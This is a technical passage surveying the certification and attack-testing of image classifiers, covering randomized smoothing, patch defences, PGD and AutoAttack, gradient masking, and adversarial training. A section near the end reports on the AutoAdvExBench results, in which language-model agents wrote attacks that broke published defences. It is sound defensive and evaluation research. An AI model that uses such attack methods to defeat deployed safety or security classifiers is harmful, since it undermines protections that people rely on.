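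This conversion becomes much worse for larger images, because the corners of an L∞ ball of radius ε are at L2 distance ε√d from its center, where d is the number of values in the image. For the guarantee to reach the corners, smoothing needs σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A) ≥ ε√d. No calculation from the same vote can avoid this condition, because a classifier with a flat boundary facing a corner can produce that vote, and its smoothed version changes its answer at distance σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). Theorists have proved that essentially the same growth with √d applies to other kinds of noise.

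For a 224 by 224 color image, the corners of the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255 are at an ℓ2 distance of 3.04 from the image, just beyond the radius of 3 at which smoothing certifies 29% of images. The corners of the 8/255 ball are at a distance of 12.2. Even if the top class wins 99% of the vote, certifying that entire ball requires noise with a standard deviation of σ = 5.2, more than five times the range from black to full brightness.

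## Which changes a guarantee covers and what it tells a defender

A certificate covers only the changes that someone has specified, and nobody has a formula for all the changes that look harmless to a person. Goodfellow and Papernot therefore say that engineers must define the legal inputs, meaning those the model ought to classify correctly, before they can prove anything. Compilers face a similar question, and their behaviour on some inputs is undefined. For image classifiers, nobody has specified which of all possible photographs are legal inputs.

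Pixel distance is a poor substitute for human judgement. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels might be black on the left and white on the right. Shifting it sideways by one pixel, which few people would notice, flips one column between black and white. This changes 96 values by 1, so the L∞ distance is 1 and the L2 distance is 9.8. The largest certified radii in the previous section were 8/255 for L∞ and 3 for L2. Enlarging the L∞ ball to include the shifted picture doesn't help, because at radius 1 it contains every possible image.

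### What attackers are free to do

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that most work on defences assumed rules that no real attacker follows. They counted well over fifty papers in which the attacker receives a random test image and may alter it only within a small distance. They propose classifying attackers by which inputs they are free to submit.

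| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given image with undetectable changes | None that the researchers found compelling |
| A given image with any changes that keep its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match that must get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that does not look suspicious | A disguise that gets a banned person past a face-recognition camera and human guards |
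| Anything that carries certain content | An advertisement in a spam image |
| Anything at all | An object that unlocks a stolen phone with face recognition |

Viewers of the illegal stream put up with cropping and odd borders, so the attacker doesn't need to be subtle. The same is true of attacks on stop signs, the field's standard example. An attacker can make cars miss a sign by putting a bag over it or knocking it down, which works against every classifier and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Designers of self-driving cars have to allow for missing signs anyway, because wind blows them over.

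Gilmer and colleagues also attacked a digit classifier that nobody had yet broken within its L∞ ball of radius 0.3. Its accuracy fell to zero when they changed only background pixels at some distance from the pen strokes, which left the digit easy to read. Drawing a line across the digit in a random direction also fooled the classifier, after a median of six tries and without access to the network. The classifier had no proof of robustness, but a proof for the ball would not have stopped either attack, since background changes of this size lie far outside it.

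The simplest method is the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified images and waits for the classifier to make a mistake. Any defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary images, as AD-CERT does, makes this attack easier.

Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagrees on this point in a separate passage. He thinks the important factors are how often attackers appear and how easily they can find and repeat an error. A defender should therefore estimate the share of inputs that come from attackers and choose the model accordingly. In one published comparison, a defended model was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

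With the CIFAR-10 accuracies given earlier, the same calculation works for AD-CERT. Suppose that an undefended network gets 95% of ordinary images right and no attacked ones, that attackers stay inside the ball, and that all errors do equal harm. If attackers send a share q of the inputs, the network trained for 8/255 is certain to do at least as well once

53.69(1 − q) + 35.84q ≥ 95(1 − q),

which requires q to be at least 54%. For the network trained for 2/255, the threshold is 20%. Errors that an attacker causes may do more harm than ordinary ones, which would lower both thresholds.

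According to Gilmer and colleagues, researchers introduced small balls around labelled images as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, not as a model of real attackers. An image very close to a labelled one can be given the same label without anyone looking at it. The researchers hoped that solutions would carry over to other kinds of change, but by 2018 this had not happened.

Robustness inside a small ball is still a sensible minimum requirement. An attacker who may make any change that preserves the content may also make a tiny one, so a classifier that fails inside a small ball fails against that attacker too. Proofs can settle whether a classifier fails inside the ball. This is a strong reason to check small balls, but a weaker reason to accept AD-CERT's loss of ordinary accuracy.

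### Patches

A patch attack replaces one region of the picture with anything the attacker likes, as a printed sticker would. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels fills 2% of a 224 by 224 image and can change 3,072 values from black to full brightness, an L2 distance of 55. Proofs for patches cover parts of the picture to remove the effect of such a change, instead of trying to bound it.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many covers, or masks, are needed for at least one to hide the patch completely, wherever it is. Along one axis, a mask of width M hides a patch of width p if the patch's centre falls within a stretch of length M − p. An image of width L therefore needs L/(M − p) masks along that axis, rounded up. With 72-pixel masks and a 32-pixel patch, a 224-pixel square image needs six across and six down, or 36.

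PatchCleanser, a defence from 2022, uses the masks in two rounds. To certify a clean image, it applies the 36 masks singly and in all 630 pairs, and all 666 masked images must get the right label. When an image of unknown origin arrives, it tries the single masks first. If none of them changes the label, that label is right, because one of the masks hides the patch. If a masked image gets a different label, PatchCleanser adds each second mask to that image and accepts the new label only if no second mask changes it. The image whose first mask hides the patch passes, because it is identical to the clean image under the same mask. An image with a wrong label fails, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the right label.

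*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser reaches 83.9% accuracy on clean ImageNet images and 62.1% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. The method can be applied to any classifier, but it works well only if the classifier can recognise partly masked images. The classifiers usually used with it on ImageNet were trained on images with blanked-out squares. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that, on German traffic signs, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of images with two ordinarily trained networks. Training the same networks on masked signs raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. The test used 2,000 images and one training run per setting.

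Running a network 666 times per image is slow. CertMask needs only one round of masking, in which every possible patch lies under exactly k masks. If the predictions on the masked pictures disagree, CertMask returns the class that has exactly k votes, or the majority class if there is none. Lyu and colleagues report up to 13.4 points more certified accuracy than PatchCleanser, but the voting rule they describe seems to allow some attacks to succeed. With 36 masks and k = 4, four masked pictures hide the patch and get the right label. An attacker could turn 31 of the other 32 to one wrong class and leave the right label on the last. The right class then has five votes and no class has four, so the rule returns the majority class, which is wrong.

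*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) instead uses a form of smoothing in which the network classifies narrow strips of the picture separately and takes a vote. With 224 strips, each 19 pixels wide, a 32-pixel patch touches at most 50 of them, so a class that leads by more than 100 votes is safe. This method takes two to five times as long as an ordinary network.

All these proofs assume that the defender knows the largest patch size, and usually that there is only one patch. A weaker guarantee can cover larger patches. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) certifies that the right label stays among the network's top k guesses. It succeeds for 29.9% to 57.3% of samples when the patch is 96 pixels wide and covers 18% of a 224 by 224 picture.

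### Rotation, scaling and camera movement

Rotating an image changes nearly every pixel, but the angle alone determines all the changes. A pixel ball large enough to contain the rotated images also contains a vast number of others, so certifiers for such changes work with the angle itself. *GSmooth* (2022) lists several earlier approaches. VeriVis tries every outcome when the angle or scale can take only finitely many values. DeepG uses linear bounds, and Semanify-NN adds a layer in front of the network that converts the task into an ordinary proof about a ball.

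Smoothing can also certify larger changes when the noise varies a single parameter, such as brightness, instead of every pixel separately. *TSS* (2020) matches the noise to the type of change. Brightness is the simplest case, because adding 0.1 and then 0.2 to every pixel is the same as adding 0.3. With random brightness changes of standard deviation 0.2 and a 99% vote, smoothing certifies any brightness change up to 0.2 × 2.33 = 0.47, if no values are cut off at black or white. In a 224 by 224 colour image, this is an L2 distance of 181. Rotation and scaling are harder because they require interpolating between pixels, so two turns of 5° don't give exactly the same picture as one turn of 10°. TSS samples many angles or scales and bounds what can happen between them. It reports the first nontrivial certificates on ImageNet against certain changes of this kind, with some loss of accuracy on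 unaltered images.

A moving camera also changes the perspective. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) proves robustness to this change for flat objects such as road signs and runways. For a flat surface, a formula shows where each pixel of the new view comes from in the original picture, so each pixel's value follows a curve as the camera's angle changes. The program samples this curve, fits straight lines below and above it, and shifts the lines to account for the curve between samples. If the lower line touches the curve at two samples 0.1° apart, and the gap between line and curve can change by at most 0.4 per degree, the line can rise above the curve by at most 0.02 between them. Lowering the line by 0.02 therefore makes the bound sound. The program then passes the lines for all pixels to a verifier.

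Durand and colleagues applied this to networks from the verification competition, with 100 images per data set. The table shows the percentage of images for which the verifier proved that a correct label stays the same.

| Camera movement | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0 to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch, 0 to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw, 0 to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forward, 0 to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
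| Sideways, 0 to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical, 0 to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

Roll and sideways movement only rotate or slant the picture, and training often includes such changes. The verifier timed out on 178 traffic-sign cases, so not all the zeros are proven failures. The angles and distances also depend on an estimated camera focal length.

The other example is closer to real use. A classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible provably gave the same answer on 16% of test images when the camera could move by 10 centimetres, and on 1% when it could turn by 1°. Its developers had not trained it for robustness. The method assumes that the lens is known and that no object blocks the view as the camera moves.

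The camera movements covered in this field can be very small, as in MetaRoom, a benchmark in the yearly competition. According to Ladner and colleagues, its networks sort images of 32 by 56 pixels into 20 classes of indoor objects. Verifiers have to prove that the label stays the same when the camera moves by, for example, 0.00001 metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) or turns by 0.00025°. That turn shifts the camera's aim on a wall five metres away by about a fiftieth of a millimetre. The benchmark records the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement and gives the verifier these ranges as a box. This discards information about how the pixels change together, which probably helps explain why the movements are so small.

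The runway test allowed a shift 10,000 times as large as MetaRoom's, but few images passed. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026), which studies robots that act on camera images, uses shifts of up to a millimetre and turns of up to 1°, respectively 100 and 4,000 times MetaRoom's. It draws these shifts and turns at random, so its guarantee is probabilistic and does not cover an attacker who picks the worst one.

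### Generated changes and object detectors

No formula describes what snow or a different handwriting style does to each pixel, but a generative network can learn to imitate such changes. One competition benchmark joins a generator to a digit classifier. Given a clean digit and a short list of numbers that controls the slant, the generator produces a slanted digit. The verifier treats the two networks as one and proves that the label stays the same for every list of numbers in a small ball. The proof covers only pictures the generator can produce. If the generator imitates real slanted handwriting badly, the proof is still valid but applies to the wrong pictures, and nobody can prove that the imitation is good.

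For an object detector, even the correct output is hard to specify. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark based on a much reduced version of the YOLO detector. This network takes 52-by-52-pixel images and proposes 845 boxes, each with a position, a class and a confidence score. The property holds if the detector still finds the original object in at least one box, with enough confidence, after every permitted change. A detector could meet this condition and also report a dozen objects that aren't there. In a car, falsely detecting a pedestrian can be dangerous too, so a full specification would have to limit false boxes.

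### Whether a certificate makes a system secure

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may currently provide "more security theater than actual security". They first make the familiar point that a stable answer may be wrong. Their example is a useless classifier that ignores the picture and always gives the same class 75% of the vote. Smoothing with noise of σ = 0.5 would certify it at a radius of 0.34 on every image. They are right, and a running system cannot fix this problem because it has no true label to compare with.

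An image that an attacker has already altered can also hold a certificate, for the wrong label. Whether the certificate rules out a successful attack depends on how its radius compares with the attacker's limit. Suppose an attacker can move an image by at most 0.5 and the system receives one with a certified radius of 0.3. The original may lie 0.4 away and have a different label, so the attack may have succeeded. If the radius is 0.6, the original must lie inside the certified ball and have the same label, so no attack has changed the label. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant for attackers who keep within the certified distance. However, the defender has to know the attacker's limit, and the examples of Gilmer and colleagues suggest that this is rarely possible for pixel distances.

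A limit on patch size is more practical, because it can match the size of a physical sticker. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that if a patch changes the label of a certified image, PatchCleanser's check never certifies the patched version. The mask that covers the patch restores the original label, so the masked images cannot all have the patched image's label. PatchCleanser therefore recovers the right label but gives the user no assurance that it is safe to rely on. MRCert can give that assurance in some cases by applying up to four masks at once. On ImageNet, it reaches 35.1% certified accuracy for attacked images with patches 16 pixels wide, assuming at most one patch per image.

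Third, attackers who can see the certified radius know that no adversarial example exists within it, so they can start their search just outside, which makes the attack faster but doesn't weaken the guarantee. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. That would help against an outsider who sees only the system's answers, but anyone with a copy of the network can compute the radius themselves. They also compare the same network with its radius public and with it secret, whereas a defender more often has to choose between a certified network and an ordinary one, whose adversarial examples may be much closer to the image.

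Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker can use a different kind of change, such as a rotation, which a pixel certificate is unlikely to cover. They conclude that a missing certificate is the only reliable signal for a user. Even that signal is weak in practice, since the runway classifier would raise an alarm on 84% of images for a movement of 10 centimetres, and a certificate may be missing only because the bounds are loose.

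They also consider the reply that partial protection is better than none. They agree, but fear that the word "guarantee" leads people to neglect other safeguards. They offer no measurements to support this claim about how people behave. The objection is also to how developers describe certificates, and developers could answer it by stating the permitted changes and the radius next to every figure.

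Most of these objections matter little when developers use certificates to compare models before release. Brau and colleagues treat certified accuracy on labelled test images as the standard measure. The evaluators know the right answers, so a classifier gets no credit for predictions that are stable but wrong. Nobody has tampered with the images, and developers don't need to show attackers the radii. Cullen and colleagues themselves cite the verification competition, with its shared code and prescribed computing environments, as a model for fair comparisons, though it leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz networks.

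The result still depends on which changes are permitted. The digit and CIFAR-10 networks that Durand and colleagues examined were less robust to pitch, yaw, and forward or vertical movement than to the small pixel changes that the verification competition uses to test such networks. The network with the highest certified accuracy for small pixel changes may therefore not be the best for a moving camera.

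## Testing by attack: what benchmark experiments have found

If no verifier can handle a classifier, its developers have to measure its robustness by attacking it. The resulting score, called empirical robust accuracy, can overestimate the true robust accuracy but not underestimate it, so a high score may mean that the classifier is robust or that the attack was weak. Researchers have spent much of the time since 2017 learning to tell these two cases apart.

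### How gradient attacks work

An attack keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss, which training lowers by adjusting the weights. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. In an L∞ ball each value can move independently, so if the loss were linear, the best attack would move every value as far as allowed in the direction of its gradient's sign. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in a single step.

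Real losses are not linear, and a direction that raises the loss at the original image may lower it a short distance away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

δ_new = clip(δ + α·sign(∇L), −ε, ε).

Here δ is the change made so far, α is the step size, and "clip" cuts any change larger than ε back to ε. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) use ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and ten steps during training, starting from a random point in the ball. If a pixel value starts 3/255 above its original level and its gradient stays positive, three steps would raise the change to 5/255, 7/255 and 9/255, but the clip cuts the last to 8/255. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) found in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* that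 images made with plain PGD on public models still fool commercial systems, even though the method is old and simple.

PGD misses adversarial examples if the evaluator chooses a bad step size, too few steps or an unsuitable loss. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, removes these choices. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool and quotes its developers' phrase "parameter-free, computationally affordable, and user-independent". AutoAttack runs four attacks. The first two are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD) that use different losses and set their own step size. The third, FAB, looks for the nearest image across the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help the attack. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

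Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. Their documentation shows how measured accuracy depends on the attack, using 50 CIFAR-10 images and a network from 2019. The network labels 46 of the images correctly without an attack, 29 (58%) under plain PGD, and 27 under APGD with the usual loss. Adding APGD with a second loss lowers the count to 26 (52%). The network's accuracy on the full test set is 59.53% under all four attacks, so 50 images give only a rough estimate.

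A full evaluation takes a lot of computation, because each altered image requires dozens of runs through the network. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses only a quarter of the test images and a reduced set of attacks, and reports scores about half a percentage point above those in the ranking. The most effective versions of APGD, which also take the most computation, are "targeted", meaning that they push the image towards one chosen wrong class at a time. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, present a version that needs no target, takes less computation and is almost as effective.

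### How a defence can hide its gradients

A gradient attack fails when the gradient carries no useful information, even if many adversarial examples exist. Researchers call this gradient masking or obfuscated gradients. According to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), it is the most common reason for false claims of robustness.

A defender can accidentally make PGD fail by making the network's scores larger. Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 2.5, 2 and 1, and the first class is right. Multiplying every score by 1,000 changes no prediction, so every adversarial example still fools the network. But the gradient of the usual loss is proportional to the probability that the network assigns to the wrong classes, which is now about 10⁻²¹⁷. A 32-bit program rounds this to zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point. The network then appears highly robust in the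 test, although it is exactly as vulnerable as before.

The second loss in AutoAttack, the "difference of logits ratio", avoids this problem. It divides the gap between the scores of the right class and its closest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, the ratio is 0.5/1.5 before the multiplication and 500/1,500 after it, so the attack works equally well in both cases.

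Other defences are designed to hide the gradient. If a program rounds each pixel value to one of eight levels before classifying the image, a tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker can keep the rounding when running the network but leave it out when calculating the gradient. If the program crops or shifts the image at random, a single gradient is unreliable, but the attacker can average many.

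Several checks can show that an attack is failing. At ε = 1 the L∞ ball contains every possible image, so an effective attack should reduce the accuracy to zero. PGD with many steps should find at least as many errors as FGSM with one. An attack that uses gradients has more information than one that doesn't, so if Square Attack finds adversarial examples that PGD missed, the gradients are probably misleading. They are probably also misleading if adversarial examples made for an undefended network fool the defended network more often than examples made for the defended network itself.

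A defence that fails one of these checks should be tested with a better attack, but passing all of them does not prove that it is robust. An automated check in *Auto-ART* (2026) detected masked gradients in 11 of 12 configurations known to have them. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 64%.

In RobustBench, Croce and colleagues deal with the problem by accepting only classifiers that generally have nonzero gradients, use no randomness and run no optimization procedure while classifying. In their experience, defences that break these rules often hinder gradient attacks without becoming much more robust. They exempt defences with provable guarantees, such as randomized smoothing, from this criticism. They argue that a fixed set of attacks is mostly accurate enough for the remaining classifiers. They also invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks, partly so that nobody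 can succeed by tuning a defence to AutoAttack.

### Published defences that later attacks broke

Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Researchers broke most of them in groups, because breaking a single defence is rarely considered a research contribution.

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner broke ten detectors, programs meant to recognise altered images and reject them. An attack aimed only at the classifier can leave traces that a detector picks up, but an attacker who knows about the detector can include its output in the loss, so that every step works towards fooling both the classifier and the detector. Carlini and Wagner beat the detectors by designing loss functions that the original tests had not tried.

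The following year, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke most of the defences they examined from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Carlini and colleagues put the number broken at eight. The usual fault was obfuscated gradients. The defences made gradients useless, so gradient attacks failed against them, and developers took this failure as evidence of robustness.

These results persuaded researchers to use adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke thirteen defences from three leading conferences. The developers of those defences had tried adaptive attacks, but their evaluations were incomplete. Some of the new attack strategies worked on more than one defence, but no single strategy would have broken all thirteen. In 2022 another group broke nine defences that adjust the image or the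 network during classification, the kind that RobustBench excludes.

Brau and colleagues describe the same pattern for input transformations, denoising and detectors. A defence works against known attacks until somebody uses a stronger attack or just tunes an old one better. One likely reason is that developers stop searching when their own attack fails, because they hoped it would. AutoAttack reduces this problem because the defender does not choose its settings. The *RobustBench* paper reports that, in a large comparison, AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original publications in almost every case.

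Attack experiments can also underestimate robustness. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* examines a 2024 attack on a defence that combines several resolutions of the same image. The attack's code allowed changes of up to 160/255, twenty times the stated limit of 8/255. When the code kept to the limit, the defence retained some robustness. Such an error is easy to detect by measuring how far the altered images are from the originals, but a failed search is harder to check because it leaves no image to examine.

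### Why adversarial training has held up

Adversarial training has survived these re-evaluations better than any other defence without a proof of robustness. The attack used in training is usually PGD. Ten-step PGD makes each iteration take about nine times as much computation as in standard training, according to Bartoldson and colleagues.

Adversarial training adds no rounding, randomness or detector to the classifier, so an attacker can calculate gradients as easily as for an undefended network. It also trains the classifier on the type of attack that evaluators use, and different attacks then give similar accuracy figures. Bartoldson and colleagues note that accuracy under 40 steps of PGD is usually only about one percentage point higher than under AutoAttack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) tests BETA, an attack that pushes the image towards each wrong class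 and keeps the most damaging result, and finds that it matches AutoAttack.

Agreement between attacks is weaker evidence than a proof, because all of them could miss the same adversarial examples. Tjeng and colleagues provide some reassurance: they computed the exact error of their digit classifier trained against attacks, and PGD came within one percentage point of it. If attacks come this close on large networks too, the published accuracies are nearly right. Nobody can confirm that they do, because large networks can be almost impossible to verify, as the CIFAR-10 example of Melis and colleagues showed.

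The training procedure itself gives no guarantee. Brau and colleagues point out that PGD gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so training can reduce this bound without reducing the worst-case loss itself. The network can also learn to resist attacks on its training images without resisting them on new ones. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* shows this for a network trained with ten-step PGD. The network's robust accuracy on test images jumped at the first reduction in learning rate, after 100 passes through the data, and then fell as training continued.

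The resistance gained from adversarial training is also specific to the changes used in that training. In RobustBench's documentation, an ordinary network has an accuracy of 74.4% on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest artificial fog, while three robust networks have accuracies of 38.8%, 22.0% and 31.1%. But adversarial training does help on average across all the kinds of corruption in that test, such as noise and blur.

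Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The robust CIFAR-10 networks in *VanillaBench* (2026) classify 82% to 94% of these correctly, compared with 99.44% for the ordinary network used as a reference. The loss is still substantial when the ordinary network has the same architecture.

This loss is still much smaller than the loss from certified training. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255. It becomes a better choice than an undefended network with 99.44% clean accuracy once attackers send about 7% of the inputs, by the break-even calculation from the previous section. For the certified classifier AD-CERT, the threshold is 56%. A defender who can accept test results instead of a proof therefore has a reason to use adversarial training against much rarer attacks, provided that the attackers stay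 within the ball and the true robust accuracy is close to 73.71%.

### How high the scores are and what limits them

The table shows the best results over time for CIFAR-10 at an L∞ distance of 8/255. Accuracies are in percent, and robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack. WideResNets are convolutional networks, and the two numbers give their depth and relative width.

| Year | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
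|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 92.23 | 66.56 |
| 2023 | Modified WideResNet-70-16 | 93.27 | 71.07 |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| 2025 | Vision transformer (Wu and colleagues) | 95.76 | 74.97 |

All rows except the last come from RobustBench. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed the 2024 network as first in that ranking. The higher figure in the last row comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* by Wu, Song and colleagues (2025). Their lead of 1.26 percentage points equals 126 of the 10,000 test images.

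Much of the progress since 2021 has come from generated training images. Wu and colleagues trained a smaller transformer on different mixtures of real and generated images. Its accuracy under 40 steps of PGD was 56.85% with only real images and 73.77% when nine tenths were generated. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million generated images for their best network, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 real training images.

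Some proposed improvements have done less well in the ranking. MeanSparse, for example, alters a trained network to make it more robust. RobustBench lists two networks altered this way at 73.10% and 68.94%, below the 73.71% and 71.07% for unaltered networks of the same architectures.

To estimate how far the current method can go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They then fitted a formula to the loss under attack:

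L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and α and β are fitted constants unrelated to PGD's step size. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the data set grows, but E does not change with either. B and E depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. The formula predicts that accuracy levels off at about 90% even with unlimited perfect images.

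People also reach only about 90% on these images, according to a small experiment by the same researchers. They ran AutoAttack on their best network, showed people the images that fooled it, and estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label. One test picture of a horse had changed so much that people no longer agreed it was a horse, but a classifier would still have to call it a horse to score 100% on this benchmark.

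This undermines the assumption that every image inside the L∞ ball of 8/255 deserves the same label. It affects proofs as much as tests, because a classifier could be certified on the whole ball around such a picture only if it disagreed with people. Whether people are misled probably depends on the network under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which images made to fool ordinary networks misled people only when they had little time to look, while images made to fool robust networks misled them more easily.

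Reaching the human level of about 90% would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest GPUs of 2024. The researchers' best network took more than 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extends their formula to as much as a billion times that amount, and the exact number deserves little trust. The more modest conclusion that enlarging today's networks will not close the gap at an affordable cost seems sound. Better methods could still narrow the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous record with 20% less computation by choosing the sizes of network and data set more carefully.

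Tests on this benchmark still expose flaws in the best defences, so defences have not reached the point at which Goodfellow and Papernot expected verification to become necessary. The best network misclassifies a quarter of the images, either unaltered or under attack, and only some of those images have become ambiguous to people. For the other three quarters, testing cannot show whether the attacks missed an adversarial example. The best certified accuracy at this radius among the classifiers described earlier is 40.39%, about 35 percentage points below the best accuracy under attack.

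### AI agents as attackers

Adaptive attacks are slow to develop, and every expert designs them differently. An AI agent that could read a defence's code and write an attack would make them quicker to develop and repeatable. In 2023 Carlini broke a defence called AI-Guardian with a language model's help. AutoAdvExBench tests whether agents can develop such attacks on their own.

Carlini and colleagues built the benchmark by automatically filtering 612,495 research papers down to 1,652 that might describe defences. They manually selected 211 distinct defences with public code and got those from 46 papers to run, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse. The agent receives a defence's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may change them, and must return altered images within that limit. It succeeds if the classifier's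 accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the unaltered ones.

The benchmark's strongest early agents worked in four stages: getting the defence running, making it differentiable so that it had usable gradients, trying FGSM, and extending this to a full PGD attack. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, the agent got 31 of the 51 research defences running and made 22 differentiable. FGSM worked on 13 and PGD on 11. Old software was a particular obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow. In one case the agent replaced a missing gradient with the sum of the input pixels, which does not help find an adversarial example. The agent never found the remedy for obfuscated gradients.

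The final version of the study, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), adds a newer model and combinations of agents. The table shows the share of defences broken, and its figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from the earlier version.

| Attacker | 24 course exercises | 51 research implementations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
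| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The earlier version gives both 13% and 17% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the research code. A successful attack does not always refute the published defence, because the researchers may have run a simplified version of it or used poor settings.

These scores are old by AI standards, since the project's results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most attempts failed at running and repairing unfamiliar code. Models have since become much better at this, so current agents would probably break considerably more of the 51 defenses.

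When an automated agent reports that it has broken a defence, a short program can already check the result by measuring the size of each change and running the classifier on the altered images, so nobody has to trust the agent. The attacks cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence in the early experiments. A developer could run one before publishing, and a reviewer could run another without relying on the developer's choice of attack.

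A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. If experts could eventually break 90 of 100 new defences, and an agent breaks 37 of those 90, then 53 of the 63 survivors are still breakable. Surviving the agent's attacks therefore lowers the chance that a defence is breakable only from 90% to 84%. If the agent broke 80 of the 90, half of the 20 survivors would be sound.

The value of such a test therefore depends on what share of the breakable defences the agent can break. Evaluators can estimate this share only from defences with known weaknesses, and the estimate depends heavily on which defences they choose. Claude Opus 4 did barely better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the course exercises, but it broke more than twice as many defences in the research code. An agent's record on known weaknesses may be just as poor a guide to how it will do against a defence that fails in a new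 way. The thirteen defences of 2020 failed in ways that were new to the experts who had tested them.

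## Testing borrowed from software engineering

A failed attack does not show how much of a network's behaviour remains untested. For ordinary programs, software engineers measure this with coverage, a record of which statements and branches have run during testing. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program with a fault that only the number 0xdeadbeef can trigger. Random inputs would almost never find the fault, but a coverage report would show that one branch had never run.

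A neural network's code does not branch according to what is in the image. Every image passes through the same multiplications and additions, and the weights determine which images the network classifies as stop signs and which as yield signs. Pei and colleagues ran ten random inputs through each of 15 networks, and in every case the ten inputs executed 100% of the code.

Testers also need an "oracle", a source of expected outputs. People can label a fixed set of test images, but not the many thousands of new ones that a test program generates. An oracle for these is hard to build because an image classifier has no formal specification. Marijan and Gotlieb (2022), in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, attribute the lack of an oracle largely to non-deterministic behaviour in learning systems, but an image classifier with fixed weights gives the same answer to the same image, apart from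 rounding.

### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed measuring test coverage by counting neurons instead of program statements. A neuron is covered if its output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test input, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons that are covered. With outputs rescaled from 0 to 1 within each layer and t = 0.75, ten random images covered 26% to 33% of the neurons in digit classifiers and at most 1.5% in ImageNet classifiers.

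Full coverage can still miss a failure, even in a tiny network. Take

g(x) = 0.25 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(2x − 0.8), for x between −1 and 1,

which is supposed to be positive everywhere. The single test x = 1 activates both ReLUs and gives 0.45, so the test passes and coverage at a threshold of zero is 100%. But g is negative for every x between 0.25 and 0.55. Ordinary programs can also fail after tests have run every statement, so the useful question is whether tests with higher coverage tend to find more faults.

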